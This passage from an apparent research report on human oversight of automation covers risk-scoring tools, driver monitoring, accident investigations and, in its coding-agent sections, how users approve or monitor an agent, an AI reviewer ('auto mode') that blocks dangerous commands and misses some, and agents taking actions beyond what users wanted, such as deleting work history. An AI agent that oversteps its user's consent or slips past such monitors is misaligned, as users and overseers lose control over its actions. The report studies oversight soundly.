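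Before the tool arrived, the county investigated 58% of the calls that would have deserved a mandatory label, and afterwards it investigated 71%. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the increase to the tool, but they also found that staff investigated these high-risk calls about equally often whatever score the screen displayed. This is difficult to explain, because if the score or the label caused the increase, it should have been smaller for families who were given low scores by mistake.

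The recalculated scores may be part of the reason. Some differed from the displayed scores because information about a family, such as which adult was the suspected abuser, had changed since the call. If investigations added such information, the recalculated score would sometimes reflect what an investigator found, and staff would appear to have foreseen it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the technical fault, but the study probably still somewhat overstates how well staff spotted errors.

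The county's staff had also learned to judge calls before they had scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Bainbridge had the same concern about plants that rely on the skills of former manual operators, and it applies here to a tool that mostly just displays a number.

### Caseworkers who discounted the score

More recent evidence from Douglas County, Colorado, shows staff paying close attention to the case and little to a risk-scoring tool. Teams of caseworkers there meet to decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. The county introduced a tool that displays a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will be removed from home within two years. It labels nothing as mandatory, so it is an informing aid.

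In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings, which covered 207 reports. As part of a randomised trial, some teams could see the risk score and others could not. Those who could were supposed to discuss the report and reach a view first, then look at the score and make a final decision.

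The teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, most of it on the evidence before anyone looked at a score. They spent about three minutes on the family's history, four and a half on the new allegations and almost three on discussion. They accepted the score without question when it matched their decision, but otherwise they usually explained why the tool must be wrong, for instance because it gave too much weight to old events or could not account for a family already seeing a social worker. They found scores in the middle of the range useless.

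Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision, both times towards taking the report more seriously. They found no significant association between scores and decisions (p = .72), but the estimate is imprecise. The reported statistics are compatible with a score 10 points higher raising the odds of an investigation by about 80% or lowering them by about 60%.

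Some of the caseworkers' objections were sound, because the tool did not use the new allegations. Others were based on guesses. The teams often assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised a score, but the tool did not use criminal records. Some caseworkers admitted that they had not read the training materials. Because the caseworkers questioned only the scores they disagreed with, they would have missed any error that supported their decision.

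Having the teams decide before they saw the score may explain much of this. In the experiments with AI advice, people who committed to an answer first also became less willing to use the advice. A team that has just spent 12 minutes reaching agreement has little reason to reopen the decision because of a score. The transcripts show that people can be thoroughly engaged in a decision and still hardly use an informing aid. Whether that was a mistake is unclear, because nobody knows which scores were wrong.

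### When overriding makes the result worse

An override is useful only if the person's choice is better than the software's. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, tested this with 2022 data from the Swedish employment service. The service's algorithm predicts how likely people are to find work and recommends either a support programme or an independent job search, but caseworkers make the decision. They meet each person remotely, and the booking system assigns caseworkers to meetings more or less at random, so differences in results are unlikely to come from some having easier cases.

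Rambjer looked at the employment rate among people whom caseworkers left to search for work independently. If the number of people receiving support stays the same, a higher rate in this group means better targeting, because support is going to those who need it most. The rate under caseworkers' decisions was 1.3 percentage points lower than Rambjer estimates it would have been if the algorithm had decided alone. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm.

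Caseworkers had some ability to judge people's job prospects. When they rejected a recommended programme because they thought someone would soon find work, the people they picked found jobs more often than a random selection would have. Rambjer concludes that caseworkers were probably pursuing other aims as well. For example, they gave more programme places to people born in Sweden, to whom the algorithm had offered fewer places than their job prospects warranted. Employment then fell among people born in Sweden and did not change among immigrants.

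Better targeting is not the only possible aim, since a programme might do the most good for someone who is not at the highest risk. But departing from the algorithm's recommendations also lowered employment on average. The higher of the Polish and Swedish override rates is therefore not necessarily a sign of better oversight, because more overriding in Sweden would probably have meant fewer people in work.

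### Workload, time and the cost of disagreeing

Polish clerks received a category and almost always accepted it, while Allegheny hotline staff received a number and corrected some of its errors. This difference is consistent with the claim that people engage more with systems that inform, but the two offices also differed in many other ways.

| System | What staff saw | What disagreeing required | What happened |
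|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | A recommended category | A justification | Staff openly overrode about 1% to 4% |
| Allegheny, labelled calls | A score and an instruction to investigate | A supervisor's approval | Staff overrode 34% |
| Douglas County | A score, after discussion | Nothing extra | Two decisions changed because of a high score |
| Sweden | A recommended form of support | A recorded reason, if rejecting a programme | Overrides worsened results on average |

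The formal difficulty of overriding a tool does not explain the pattern. Allegheny's staff needed a supervisor's approval, which seems a greater obstacle than the written justification required in Poland, yet they overrode the tool far more often. The consequences staff expect may matter more than the rule itself. A clerk who rejects the computer's category puts a personal decision on file and can no longer blame the computer for a mistake.

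Workload could explain more, because it can raise or lower override rates. Suppose a Polish clerk sees 20 people a day and each justification takes 15 minutes. Correcting 10% of the categories would take half an hour that the clerk does not have, so agreeing saves work. In Allegheny, following the label creates work, because the county then has to send an investigator. The county still investigated about 45% of calls after it adopted the tool, which De-Arteaga and colleagues think is because its resources were limited. Some of the 34% may therefore be families the county could not visit. A shortage of investigators would not by itself explain why staff rejected mistaken labels more often than correct ones.

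Checks also take up staff time, while the benefit goes to someone else. If a clerk spends 15 minutes on an override that gets an unemployed person onto a training course, the check is clearly worthwhile for the two of them together, but the clerk only loses time. This problem would remain if the software gave information instead of recommendations.

*How Context Matters*, a later study of the Polish system, argues that research on over-reliance has concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected the setting. It identifies policy, organisation, professionalism and technology as influences on how well front-line staff oversee software. The level of automation falls under only the last of these.

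The Allegheny tool gave staff only a score for most calls but told them to investigate some, which allows a comparison within a single office. Staff were better at discounting inflated scores near the top of the scale, where the tool could label an investigation mandatory, than in the lower ranges, where they investigated overrated families about as often as correctly rated ones. This is weak evidence against the claim that recommendations discourage people from thinking for themselves. Staff already investigated few of the families with lower scores, which left less room for an error to show, and they may have looked hardest at the calls that would need a supervisor's signature to close.

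## Records of acting systems: driving automation and coding agents

People who drive partly automated cars or use coding agents supervise systems that act, whereas the clerks and caseworkers in the last section made each decision themselves.

Partial driving automation steers the car and controls its speed, while the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over but doesn't approve anything in advance. A coding agent writes and runs programs, and its user can approve each action or let the agent run without approval. The driving studies mainly compare automation with manual driving, and the coding records mostly compare ways of supervising an agent. Both show how people oversee systems that act, but not whether the same people would be more careful with a system that only provides information.

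### Where drivers look

In *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, de Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014) compared manual driving with two kinds of automation. Adaptive cruise control keeps a safe distance from the car ahead while the driver steers. In what they called highly automated driving, the car also steers.

| | Manual | Adaptive cruise control | Highly automated |
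|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported workload (0 to 100) | 43.5 | 38.6 | 22.7 |
| Tasks completed on a screen in the car, compared with manual driving | 100% | 112% | 261% |

Drivers' attention to the road changes most when the car takes over the steering. People who steer have to look at the road and make a correction at least every three seconds, so they have little time for anything else even with cruise control on. Once the car steers, they lose that reason to look, much as a nurse no longer has to read a pump's display when the pump sets the dose.

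Drivers can also use the attention that automation frees to watch the road better. De Winter and colleagues found that drivers who were told or motivated to look for objects around them could be more aware of their surroundings with either kind of automation than when driving manually. Drivers who did other things were less aware.

The 2025 meta-analysis by Vasta and Biondi covers only partial automation and combines 41 studies with 1,482 participants. The differences below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the measure was higher with automation than in manual driving.

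| Outcome | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | −0.04 | −0.15 to +0.08 |
| Looking away from the road and mirrors | +0.51 | +0.29 to +0.73 |
| Other activities, all studies | +0.28 | +0.05 to +0.51 |
| Other activities, simulators only | +0.76 | +0.48 to +1.03 |
| Other activities, real roads only | +0.11 | −0.07 to +0.29 |

The workload result differs from the older one partly because de Winter and colleagues compared workload using only self-reports and included cars that drivers did not have to watch all the time. In Vasta and Biondi's studies, drivers rated manual driving as more demanding only when they also had another task. Supervising the car seems to be about as much work as driving it, which fits Bainbridge's view that watching a machine is hard in itself.

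The change in where drivers look is the best-supported finding. The change did not differ significantly between simulators and real roads, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign that journals had favoured positive results. Some of the extra glances at the instrument panel could be part of supervising the car, but drivers also looked more at other things away from the road.

The evidence on other activities, such as using a phone, is mixed. The large increase found in simulators comes from only three groups of drivers, and people may feel freer to pick up a phone where they cannot crash. On real roads, the difference could be zero. There were also signs of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller than the average.

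These measures mostly concern how much time and attention drivers spend checking, and none shows whether drivers notice when the car makes a mistake. Even when drivers do look away, a short glance on an empty road may be harmless.

### Drivers over weeks and months

Several studies followed people in ordinary driving for longer, again with mixed results. Dunn and colleagues, as summarised by Vasta and Biondi, found that one group of 30 drivers looked away from the road more when using automation and did more other tasks that needed their eyes or hands. A second group of 120 drivers showed no difference in either. Noble and colleagues followed 19 drivers for up to a year. With automation on, these drivers looked away more often and their longest glances were longer, but browsing on a phone was the only other activity they were more likely to do.

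Experience may explain some of the disagreement. In two of the on-road studies in the meta-analysis, drivers who had used partial automation before gave more attention to other tasks when it was on. The attentional model of complacency predicts this, since each uneventful trip makes looking away seem safer.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, published two studies in 2024, each lasting a month. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that people driving a Volvo with Pilot Assist were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system, and were much more likely to check a phone, eat or do something similar than when they drove unassisted.

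The Volvo study had 29 participants in three groups. CarExpert's *study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction* reports that one group had the standard software, another had improved lane centring, and a third had improved attention reminders. The first two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month, but the third did not. This might suggest that better reminders help, though the researchers could not say that the software caused the difference.

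In the other study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla with Autopilot. According to Malay Mail (2024), they covered over 19,300 km with the system on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every 5 km. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel, and this mostly stopped the warnings from escalating.

A nudge of the steering wheel shows that a driver noticed the warning, but not that the driver looked at the road. Many of the drivers learned how the reminders were timed and could respond to them with little effort. People in the space capsule experiments similarly opened the right readings without taking them in. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes would be a better check than one that detects only a hand on the wheel, though a driver can look at the road without paying attention.

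An earlier study, IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, reports that drivers were more likely to take both hands off the wheel when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually. This was not true of drivers using only adaptive cruise control, a less automated system that left them to steer. But some of these drivers looked at or picked up their phones more than in manual driving, and did so increasingly as they got used to the system.

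These studies mainly cover uneventful driving, so they are weak evidence of how well drivers take over in an emergency, such as the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian.

### How experienced users supervise a coding agent

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. By default, it originally asked users to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervised it in late 2025 and early 2026. The figures come from the company that sells the product.

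Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the time from when the agent starts work to when it stops.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent but supervise it differently. Users who approve every action can stop a mistake by refusing permission, so they seldom need to interrupt, whereas users who let the agent run have to step in while it works.

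This is plausible, but the two rates do not establish it. Anthropic measured users who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the February report averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from others from the start. The default settings required approval, so some of the change may come from users discovering other settings. A higher interruption rate per turn may also reflect harder tasks or longer turns. If turns become twice as long, a rise from 5% to 9% means slightly fewer interruptions per minute.

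People also interrupt agents for many reasons other than mistakes. Anthropic used its own model to classify 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14%, the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. An interruption shows that the user was paying attention at that moment, but the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many errors users caught.

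Fewer interventions can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, so the staff may have had less to correct. Intervention counts, like override rates in hospitals and job centres, mean little without the machine's error rate.

### Why people approve almost everything

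Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve nearly every action it asks about. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and later 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It takes this as a sign of approval fatigue.

A high approval rate alone is not evidence of fatigue. If three requests in 100 were dangerous, users who rejected only those three would still approve 97%. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they read some of what it asks them to approve. But a plan is more often a matter of taste, and a user may reject a sound one just to adjust it.

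An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

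The low overall rate is striking because the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. In the 2012 space capsule experiments, by contrast, most people caught the aid's first wrong diagnosis, but they had trained for the task and knew they should check. The coding testers had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than programmers at work. The drop within sessions is less certain than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Unless the command's timing was random, the testers who got through 50 requests may simply have been quicker to click "approve".

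Anthropic compared the testers with *auto mode*, in which another AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point.

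Anthropic tested an early version of auto mode on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In many of the missed cases, it detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some work does not clearly permit the agent to delete the work's history. Anthropic said auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who already reviewed every action carefully.

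The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval requests will not make people behave safely, but points out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Also, an AI model judged how serious the harm was.

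By June 2026, 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or told the agent to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Requiring approval for every action can therefore lead to less oversight than requiring it for fewer actions, if people respond by turning the checks off.

### Watching with the power to interrupt

Requiring people to approve every action seems safer than having them monitor the agent, as long as they read what they approve. If they are distracted, an agent that needs approval waits for them, while a monitored agent carries on.

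Suppose a nurse has five minutes a day to oversee a hospital agent that takes 100 actions, five of which could harm a patient. If she has to approve all 100, she has three seconds for each. If the 95 harmless actions go through automatically, she has a minute for each of the other five. More automatic approval gives her more time to catch a dangerous mistake, provided the software correctly identifies the five risky actions. If it approves one of those automatically, she may never see it.

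Monitoring works only if the person is watching and can stop or undo an action before it does harm. A programmer can often restore an earlier version of a file, while a driver may have only seconds to respond. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions taken by agents built on its models are irreversible, but at that rate an agent that takes 500 actions would take four it could not undo. It would make sense to require approval for irreversible actions and let the person monitor the rest.

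The driving studies suggest caution about relying on monitoring, because drivers can interrupt at any time and still look away more when automation is on. Users of coding agents also have other work to do. Nuro, a company Anthropic describes, runs agents overnight and has people review the finished changes in the morning, so nobody can interrupt the agents while the engineers sleep. Human oversight then depends on the limits the engineers set beforehand and how carefully people review the result.

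Human involvement may also be lower where the work is harder to follow. Anthropic estimates that, across agents built on its models, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a person when none was involved.

### Twice the output, with less review

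Programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can review before merging it into the shared code. This review becomes more important if users no longer approve an agent's individual actions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer.

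They analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month before the target and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not explain all of the increase, and their more cautious estimate of its effect is 1.46 times. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

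| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, and people reviewed more of them overall but a smaller share. For every 100 earlier pull requests, people reviewed 89 and left 11 unreviewed. By the end, there were 310 for every earlier 100, of which people reviewed about 211 and left 99 unreviewed. The number with written human comments rose from 39 to about 65. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests and responded mostly by approving more of them without comment.

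Despite this, developers merged roughly the same share of pull requests, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. The steady merge rate is weak evidence that quality held up, because lighter review may let more faulty changes through.

A reversal, or *revert*, is better evidence, but somebody has to notice the fault first. Suppose 4% of changes were faulty before developers used AI, and developers noticed and reversed half of the faulty ones. The revert rate would be 2%. If 8% were faulty afterwards and developers noticed and reversed only a quarter of those, the revert rate would still be 2%, but the share of changes with undetected faults would have risen from 2% to 6%.

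The flat rates could also mean that the AI reviewers were effective. He and colleagues found no sign that developers were especially likely to submit a bug fix soon after merging an AI-written change. But they estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They had no records of the underlying problems, so they could not tell whether those fixes were for old faults or new ones. They conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but that they cannot rule out slower or hidden harms.

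To find out, the company could ask experienced programmers to examine a random sample of merged changes, including some that no person had reviewed. A hospital needs the same check to interpret an override rate.

The decline in review seems more likely to come from the number of changes, as the attentional model of complacency would predict, than from greater trust in AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review. After the target was set, the AI-labelled changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing.

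Records from other projects are less consistent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. But this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it probably comes from a few very productive people. The review rate was lowest for the group labelled "fleet operators", at 40% or less by the end. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before they had coding agents, so agents cannot explain all of the difference.

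*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that people merged agents' pull requests faster on average than human ones, but that pull requests from four of the five agents studied received more comments. Faster merging may reflect simpler tasks as well as less careful review, and more comments may reflect closer attention or more problems to discuss.

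## Accident investigations and military case reports

Accident investigators can spend more than a year using equipment logs, recordings and testimony to work out how one mistake got past the person who was supposed to catch it. Company records rarely explain this. Investigators' reports describe in detail how oversight fails, but they are a poor guide to the frequency of such failures.

Suppose a hospital investigates every case in which a patient receives a wrong dose. A display that only informs nurses makes 1,000 errors a year, and nurses catch 98% of them, which leaves 20 cases. An infusion pump that sets its own dose makes 50 errors a year, and nurses catch 80%, which leaves 10. The investigators' files contain twice as many failures with the display, although nurses oversee it much better. The files include only errors that nurses missed, because the hospital does not investigate the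 1,020 they caught.

Investigators also have the benefit of hindsight. They know which signs mattered, so those signs stand out from the readings that meant nothing at the time. An accident has no comparison group either, since nobody can repeat the day with a different level of automation. One accident is still enough to show that a failure is possible, and people have failed to correct systems that inform, systems that recommend and systems that act.

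### Displays that misled people

Aircraft carry many systems that gather, sort and display information for the pilots. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017), a NASA report on this information automation, describes two emergencies in which alerts confused or misdirected the crew.

In 2007, an engine's start valve stuck open on American Airlines flight 1400, and a warning light correctly came on as the aircraft climbed away from St. Louis. The pilots were not sure what the light meant and did not consult the checklist for it. Moments later the engine fire alarm sounded, which seemed to surprise the first officer. The crew then interrupted the fire checklist several times for other tasks. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that their delay in critical steps, such as cutting off fuel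 to the engine, contributed to later failures in other systems.

In 2010, an engine broke apart on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 that had just left Singapore. The alert system both listed dozens of faults and recommended how to respond to them. The crew worked through alerts for much of the next 90 minutes, often getting instructions to repeat the same actions while a fuel leak put the aircraft further out of balance. Eventually they stopped following the list, worked out which systems still functioned and landed safely. This is a rare published account of people successfully overruling a machine's advice, and it exists only because the engine failure led to an investigation.

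Neither crew was complacent. Both were working hard, and on flight 32 the alerts themselves took up much of the attention the pilots needed.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot shut off, and the crew's responses put the aircraft into a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. A stall warning sounded, but so did many other alerts, and the crew did not recognise what was happening. Some analysts also suspected that years of automatic protection had weakened pilots' skills, which would be consistent with Bainbridge's argument. A single crash is not enough evidence to separate the effect of a confusing display from that of lost practice.

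Time pressure does not explain every such failure. Kahn and colleagues also describe the British Post Office's faulty accounting system, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran local branches. The system supplied information, and people still had to decide whether to prosecute. They had far longer than a pilot to reconsider, yet they found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves than that the software was wrong.

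### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems that track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide weapons to shoot them down. According to Kahn and colleagues, both offer a similar range of automation settings. Operators can identify each radar contact themselves or let the system do it. The system can pick out threats for a person to engage, or it can fire by itself unless someone stops it.

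The Army and Navy used these settings differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said the Army's training emphasised rote drills over judgement. The Navy assigned several trained sailors to identify a contact, and they could do this manually even when Aegis was in an automatic mode.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units twice misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. The operators could have refused, so these were commission errors.

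Kahn and colleagues do not say how many seconds those operators had. The Army warned in its guidance that operators would have very little time to make decisions about ballistic missiles, and training for that threat may have discouraged them from making checks they had time for when the target was an aircraft. In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, attributed the incidents to a series of human and machine failures. It criticised Patriot's displays, software and operating rules as badly suited to the mission.

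In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes, which used the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. The crew's mistake was neither a commission error nor an omission error, because the information from Aegis was correct.

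Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of bias against automation, but their evidence is weak. In their own account, the crew seemed not to recognise what the system was showing, which suggests misreading under stress more than distrust. They also quote a Navy training manual that warns of equipment failures, but it dates from 1991, so it is not evidence of what the crew had learned by 1988.

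The passengers would probably have lived if the crew of the Vincennes had accepted the computer's identification, and the coalition airmen would probably have lived if the Patriot operators had rejected it. Training operators to trust the computer either more or less would therefore have prevented one of these mistakes and made the other more likely. Both crews needed a way to tell whether the identification they were given was right.

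The comparison shows that a system's settings reveal little about oversight unless one also knows about the organisation's training and staffing. It does not show which service oversaw its system better, because the incidents happened 15 years apart in different kinds of combat, and nobody has counted how many identifications each service's operators checked correctly.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

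On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was, and the error had gone unnoticed for more than 34 hours.

Less than an hour after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. These estimates did not account for the wind and sea pushing the ship west. The autopilot could not detect the switch, so it kept steering by the estimates.

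The GPS receiver chirped for one second and then displayed "DR" and "SOL" in very small letters, meaning that it was using dead reckoning and had no satellite position. Its screen was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers worked, and the console showed no change. Every hour the officers read the coordinates from the GPS screen to plot the ship's position on a chart, but they missed the letters. Bainbridge had warned of this kind of lapse with written logs, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

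The autopilot also had an alarm meant to catch bad position data. It made its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded the alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was using dead reckoning too, with the same heading and speed data, both positions contained the same error:

**(true position + error) − (true position + error) = 0**

The alarm therefore did not sound even when the ship was about 31 kilometres off course, more than 150 times the limit. The hourly plots could not reveal the error either, because they used positions from the same faulty receiver. A hospital would have this problem if it checked a computer-recommended dose with a second program that read the same wrong body weight from the patient's file.

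Officers could have found the true position with Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system that was working at the time of the grounding. They also had several other chances to notice that something was wrong.

| Time | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| From about 13:00 on 9 June | "DR" and "SOL" on the GPS screen | Nobody noticed |
| 18:45 on 10 June | A radar target where the chief officer expected a buoy | He took it for that buoy, but it was probably another one 15 miles away |
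| From about 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light and then high red lights | The second officer took no action |
| By 21:45 | The next buoy did not appear | The second officer told the captain he had seen it |
| After 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead | The second officer took no action |
| 22:25 | The ship ran aground | |

The officers met the signs one at a time over a day and a half, which made them less obvious than they look in a list. The wrong buoy appeared at the time, bearing and distance the chief officer expected, and glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. The later mistakes are harder to excuse, because the second officer had almost two hours to act after the lookouts' first report and could have seen Nantucket on the radar by increasing its range.

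Testimony after an accident can be unreliable. The chief officer said that he compared the GPS with Loran-C at 17:00 and 18:00 and found the positions about a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with the GPS error, which must have been many miles by then, and the NTSB concluded that the crew were not deliberately cross-checking the two.

The investigation also criticised the training and equipment. The cruise line had not bought the manufacturer's training, and the second officer had learned the system in three weeks on the job without a test. The depth alarm was still at zero, its setting for harbours. The usual setting might have given up to 40 minutes' warning. The installer had not connected the GPS receiver to a loud external alarm. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to recognise that mark.

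Earlier GPS problems had usually set off the autopilot's alarm, so the officers may have learned to wait for the alarm instead of reading the receiver's screen. The NTSB compares this to what Wiener and Curry called a *primary/backup inversion*, in which people come to treat a backup warning as their main source of information.

The autopilot was steering, but the crucial mistake was about the ship's position. The NTSB observed that watch officers had once worked out the position themselves, and that automation had reduced them to monitoring. A sailor steering by hand towards the same displayed track would probably have drifted off course too. Leaving the action to a person gives little protection if that person relies on the same wrong information as the machine.

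### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's operator was supposed to watch the road and could take control at any moment by steering or braking. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines the car's data with video of the operator.

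| Seconds before impact | The car's system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Had not yet detected the woman | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected her but classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Changed the classification repeatedly and predicted no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay | Looking down |
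| About 1 | Still delaying | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Lost control to the operator | Began to steer |

Each time the system changed its classification of the woman, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it often treated her as stationary when she was walking into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The design relied on the operator to deal with emergencies but gave no warning during the delay. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could avoid the collision entirely.

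A simple calculation shows how early an operator would have had to react. If *r* is the reaction time in seconds, *v* is the car's speed and *a* is its deceleration, stopping before the point of impact requires noticing the danger at least this many seconds before the car would reach it:

**r + v ÷ (2a)**

The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second, and police estimated that it could slow by about 9 metres per second each second. With an assumed reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the operator would have had to look up about 2.6 seconds before impact to stop in time, but looked up only about 1 second before.

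The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or hit her at a lower speed. She becomes visible on the dashboard video only about 2 seconds before the impact, but the video understates how early a driver could have seen her. Investigators who visited the road at night could see much further than the camera had.

About 19 minutes earlier, the operator had taken control three seconds after the system alerted her that it was disengaging. When the car later failed to flag a danger, she did not notice it herself. Testing operators only with announced takeovers would therefore not have revealed the problem.

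While the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. Phone records showed that it was streaming a television programme. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no activity in the 19 minutes since she had re-engaged the automation.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash. The NTSB found that this gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard. Uber could review video of its operators afterwards but rarely did. The NTSB also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

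Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever it was driving the car. Uber and Volvo said the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its emergency braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three.

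Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the simulation probably overstates how well its system would have worked. But it suggests that more automation, such as an independent emergency brake, could have made up for the operator's inattention.

Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times with the automation on. Her distraction may not have been unusual, since drivers in the IIHS's Volvo study were also often distracted while using partial automation. Uber could have learned how its other operators behaved by reviewing a sample of video from trips without a crash.

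## Laws and developers' rules that separate informing from acting

The safety operator in Tempe could brake at any moment, and Uber relied on her to do so. Some laws similarly place fewer duties on software that leaves the final decision to a person, assuming that the person will judge its output independently. US rules on medical software come close to this approach. Human approval matters much less in determining which systems the EU's AI Act regulates.

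### Medical software that only advises

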